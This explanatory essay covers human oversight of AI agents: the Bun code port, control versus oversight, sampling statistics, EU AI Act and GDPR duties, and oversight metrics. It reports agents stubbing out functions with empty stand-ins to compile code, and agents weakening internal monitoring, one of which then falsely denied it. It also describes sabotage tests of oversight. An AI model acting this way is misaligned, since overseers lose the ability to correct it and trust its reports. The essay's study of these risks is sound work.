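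Sumner didn't have to describe everything Bun should do, because the old program already did it. Anyone unsure about a piece of new code could compare it with the original. Bun's tests also made more than a million separate checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, without seeing the first copy's reasoning.

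Sumner was closely involved throughout. The work began with about three hours of discussion with Claude on how to translate common patterns, followed by a trial on three of the 1,448 files. For most of the 11 days Sumner read the agents' output and, when they went wrong, corrected their instructions. When the agents had to get the program to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

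When every test passed, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program by hand and merged the code. Before releasing it to all users, the team carried out 11 rounds of security review, tested the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and offered a trial version. The delay between merging and release gave people time to find mistakes while they were still fairly easy to correct.

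They found 19 features that the conversion had broken, although every test had passed. One mistake came from treating two similar-looking commands as equivalent. Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, but Rust's `debug_assert!` is left out of the version that users get, along with the code inside it. In some projects, losing that code broke a feature that updates web pages during development.

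An agent also mistakenly left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the lower limit. The team has fixed all 19 problems, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one.

An existing program can also be a faulty oracle. The agents copied an error that made the program count one place too far in a list, which did no visible harm until the lower limit exposed it. Even a perfect copy can't show whether the original suited its users. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, tested the new version on its own workload and chose it because it passed tests the old version failed. That was much closer to validation, since Prisma knew what it needed Bun for.

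### When agents weaken their own monitoring

The work at StrongDM and on Bun depends on agents leaving the checks in place. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened internal monitoring. According to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, the agents were doing internal coding tasks. Both considered whether to preserve the monitoring, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken it. One later wrongly denied weakening it.

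OpenAI didn't class these incidents among its most severe. It said it had no satisfying explanation yet and was testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. Two cases can't show how common the behaviour is. Even an unintentional misreading of an instruction is a serious problem if it leads a model to switch off the system that would have revealed the mistake.

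Companies can reduce this risk by preventing agents from changing their own monitoring, just as StrongDM's team hides its scenarios. They also need records that agents can't edit, since agents' own accounts may be false. A person who receives no alerts should check that the alarm still works before concluding that nothing has happened.

### Where people can intervene

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes between control and oversight. Control means operational measures, taken before or during a system's use, that prevent failures. Oversight means reviewing what happened afterwards or setting the policies the system operates under. A program that blocks refunds above £200 is control, and a monthly audit of refunds is oversight. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control, for example when someone who sees an alert can stop the system.

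People can do some of the most useful work before the system starts, by giving examples of acceptable and unacceptable results. The head of the furniture chain could describe a shop that closes for building work and say what the stock system should do. Each example then applies to thousands of later decisions. Examples help only with situations someone has thought of, so the company should add new ones when the system makes mistakes.

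Once the system is running, people can approve its irreversible steps, as long as there are few of them. At two minutes each, ten approvals a day take a manager 20 minutes, but 500 take more than 16 hours. The company can also make some of these steps reversible by holding payments overnight or keeping deleted files for a month.

Small actions also need a limit on their combined total. If a system can make refunds of up to £200 without approval and wrongly refunds £200 to each of 5,000 customers, it has paid out £1 million without breaking the rule.

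Some systems act too fast for a person to approve their actions. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an engine's fuel injectors, which engineers control with strict limits set in advance. This works because engineers understand the system and can specify the situations in which the limits must apply. A general AI agent meets situations that nobody specified, so fixed limits can rule out certain actions but can't ensure that the remaining ones serve the intended purpose.

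People can also observe what the work achieves. The furniture company could check whether customers in Leeds leave because the sofa they want is out of stock. This can reveal mistakes that nobody reading the orders would notice, but only after some harm has occurred.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model after seeing failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The failures appeared during limited internal use of the model for long tasks. OpenAI built new tests and started monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

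To stop a system, a company needs someone who notices the problem in time and has the authority to act, and it needs a safe way to stop. Halting a system halfway through moving customer records between databases, for example, could leave some records in both and others in neither. The company should therefore practise stopping the system before a real problem occurs.

### What a random sample can show

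Reading a random sample of outputs can show how often a system fails, even if those outputs have already taken effect. Suppose a person reads 300 random outputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

This probability is 5% when *p* is about 0.0099. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of outputs gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

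A limit of 1% may be good enough for clumsy wording, but it is of little use for rare disasters. Suppose the system takes 100,000 actions a month, and one in 10,000 wipes a customer's records. About ten disasters would happen each month, yet a random sample of 300 actions would have only about a 3% chance of including one. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, people would have to check about 30,000 actions without finding a failure, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million.

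The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every failure. The people who checked greenhouse gas figures for Beck and colleagues caught only 31% of the errors that depended on understanding the rules. If the reader caught only 31% of failures, 300 outputs without a detected failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 3.2%.

Sampling has to continue because last month's result may not apply once the model or the company's needs change. Suppose the system produces 5,000 outputs a day and a person reads ten of them at random. If a new fault affects 5% of outputs, the reader will come across it after about two days on average. By then, about 500 faulty outputs will have taken effect. Sampling can limit how long a common fault lasts, but preventing rare disasters requires approval and fixed limits.

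### What European law requires

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is, roughly, the company that puts the system on the market.

Suppose a company sells a system for ranking job applicants by their qualifications, and a hospital buys it to find nurses who will stay for several years. The system may rank qualifications perfectly, and so serve its intended purpose under the Act, which the provider defines, while the hospital keeps losing nurses. Still, the provider's definition makes clear what regulators should test, since they couldn't examine every customer's reasons for buying a product.

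The definition is harder to apply to general-purpose AI, which people use for almost anything. In *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, Bertuzzi (2025) notes that some providers were already trying to reduce their obligations by excluding high-risk uses in their terms.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's summary, these people must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output and override it, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. The oversight measures should be in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must verify critical decisions, with some exceptions.

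Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so a high-risk system could act without prior approval if people can still oversee it effectively. Much depends on what counts as effective, and Manheim and Homewood complain that the Act leaves standards bodies to work out what meaningful oversight is.

These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in one annex, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

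Older European law restricts decisions that only appear to be made by humans. The General Data Protection Regulation limits decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects on people. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to SCHUFA, a German credit agency, after a lender had refused someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score, and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to grant the loan.

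A company therefore can't avoid these rules just by having an employee approve whatever the score implies. The ruling concerns data protection, so it doesn't settle what effective oversight means under the AI Act. It also doesn't ban credit scores, since the law allows some automated decisions with safeguards.

### When mandatory review becomes a ritual

Some critics think requiring human review often makes matters worse. Manheim and Homewood cite warnings that such review can become an "empty procedural shell". In the worst arrangement, a person's only job is to approve the computer's decisions, and the system's designers have given them neither the information to disagree nor a practical way to act on a disagreement.

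Automation bias and high volume make this more likely. Someone who must approve 1,000 refunds in an eight-hour day has less than 30 seconds for each. If nearly all of them are correct, approving everything will usually look like good work. The customer believes a person has considered the case, and the company has someone to blame when a decision turns out badly. The company might have achieved more by spending the money for these approvals on better limits or on following up complaints.

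Manheim and Homewood reply that human review can work if the company designs the system for it and can give a substantive argument that the review does its job. The reviewer has to understand the case and have time to judge it. Manheim and Homewood see some promise in systems with variable autonomy, where a person makes the important decisions and intervenes in the others only when needed.

This reply seems right, but it supports selective review. The refund clerk could skip the ordinary cases and spend 15 minutes on each of the 30 largest or strangest, which also takes less than eight hours. The company would still need to review a random sample of the rest.

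A low rejection rate doesn't show whether the reviewer is actually checking refunds, since the system may have made few mistakes. If the reviewer also approves refunds with planted errors, the company should change the review process or stop claiming that a person checks the refunds.

### Measuring whether oversight keeps pace

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes ways to measure oversight of AI research and development as AI systems do more of it. It defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. AI could widen the gap by producing more work than people can review, or by leaving researchers with less detailed knowledge of their own systems. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave extensive records and can help check the work.

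Three of their 14 measures would also suit a company outside AI research, and two of these are fairly easy to collect. One is a list of the actions AI systems may take and the level of human approval each requires. If the furniture company's list allowed refunds of £50 without approval in January and £5,000 in June, its AI system would need more oversight, even if the model hadn't changed. The other is how much time employees spend on oversight.

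The third measure is the share of AI-generated work that later turns out to be defective, grouped by how much review it received. This is closer to what a company wants to know, but Chan and colleagues expect it to take the most effort to collect, because someone has to track each piece of work and find its defects.

Comparing defect rates can make human review look harmful when it isn't. Suppose 4% of the changes to a program that people reviewed are defective, compared with 2% of those they didn't. The reviewed changes probably have more defects because the company sent people the hardest ones. To test whether review helps, it could have people review a random selection of similar changes, as long as the rest are safe enough to release unreviewed.

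Chan and colleagues also suggest testing oversight directly. Researchers would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or manipulate results in a controlled copy of the workplace, then count how often the company's checks catch it. A low catch rate would be a clear warning, but a high one would be less conclusive, since real failures may differ from those the researchers thought to try, and the test can't measure how often a system would attempt sabotage without instructions.

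No single measure is enough, because hours of oversight, for example, would be the same whether people were reading the work or just clicking "approve". Chan and colleagues therefore recommend combining the measures. They would be especially concerned if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while more of its work was found to be defective.
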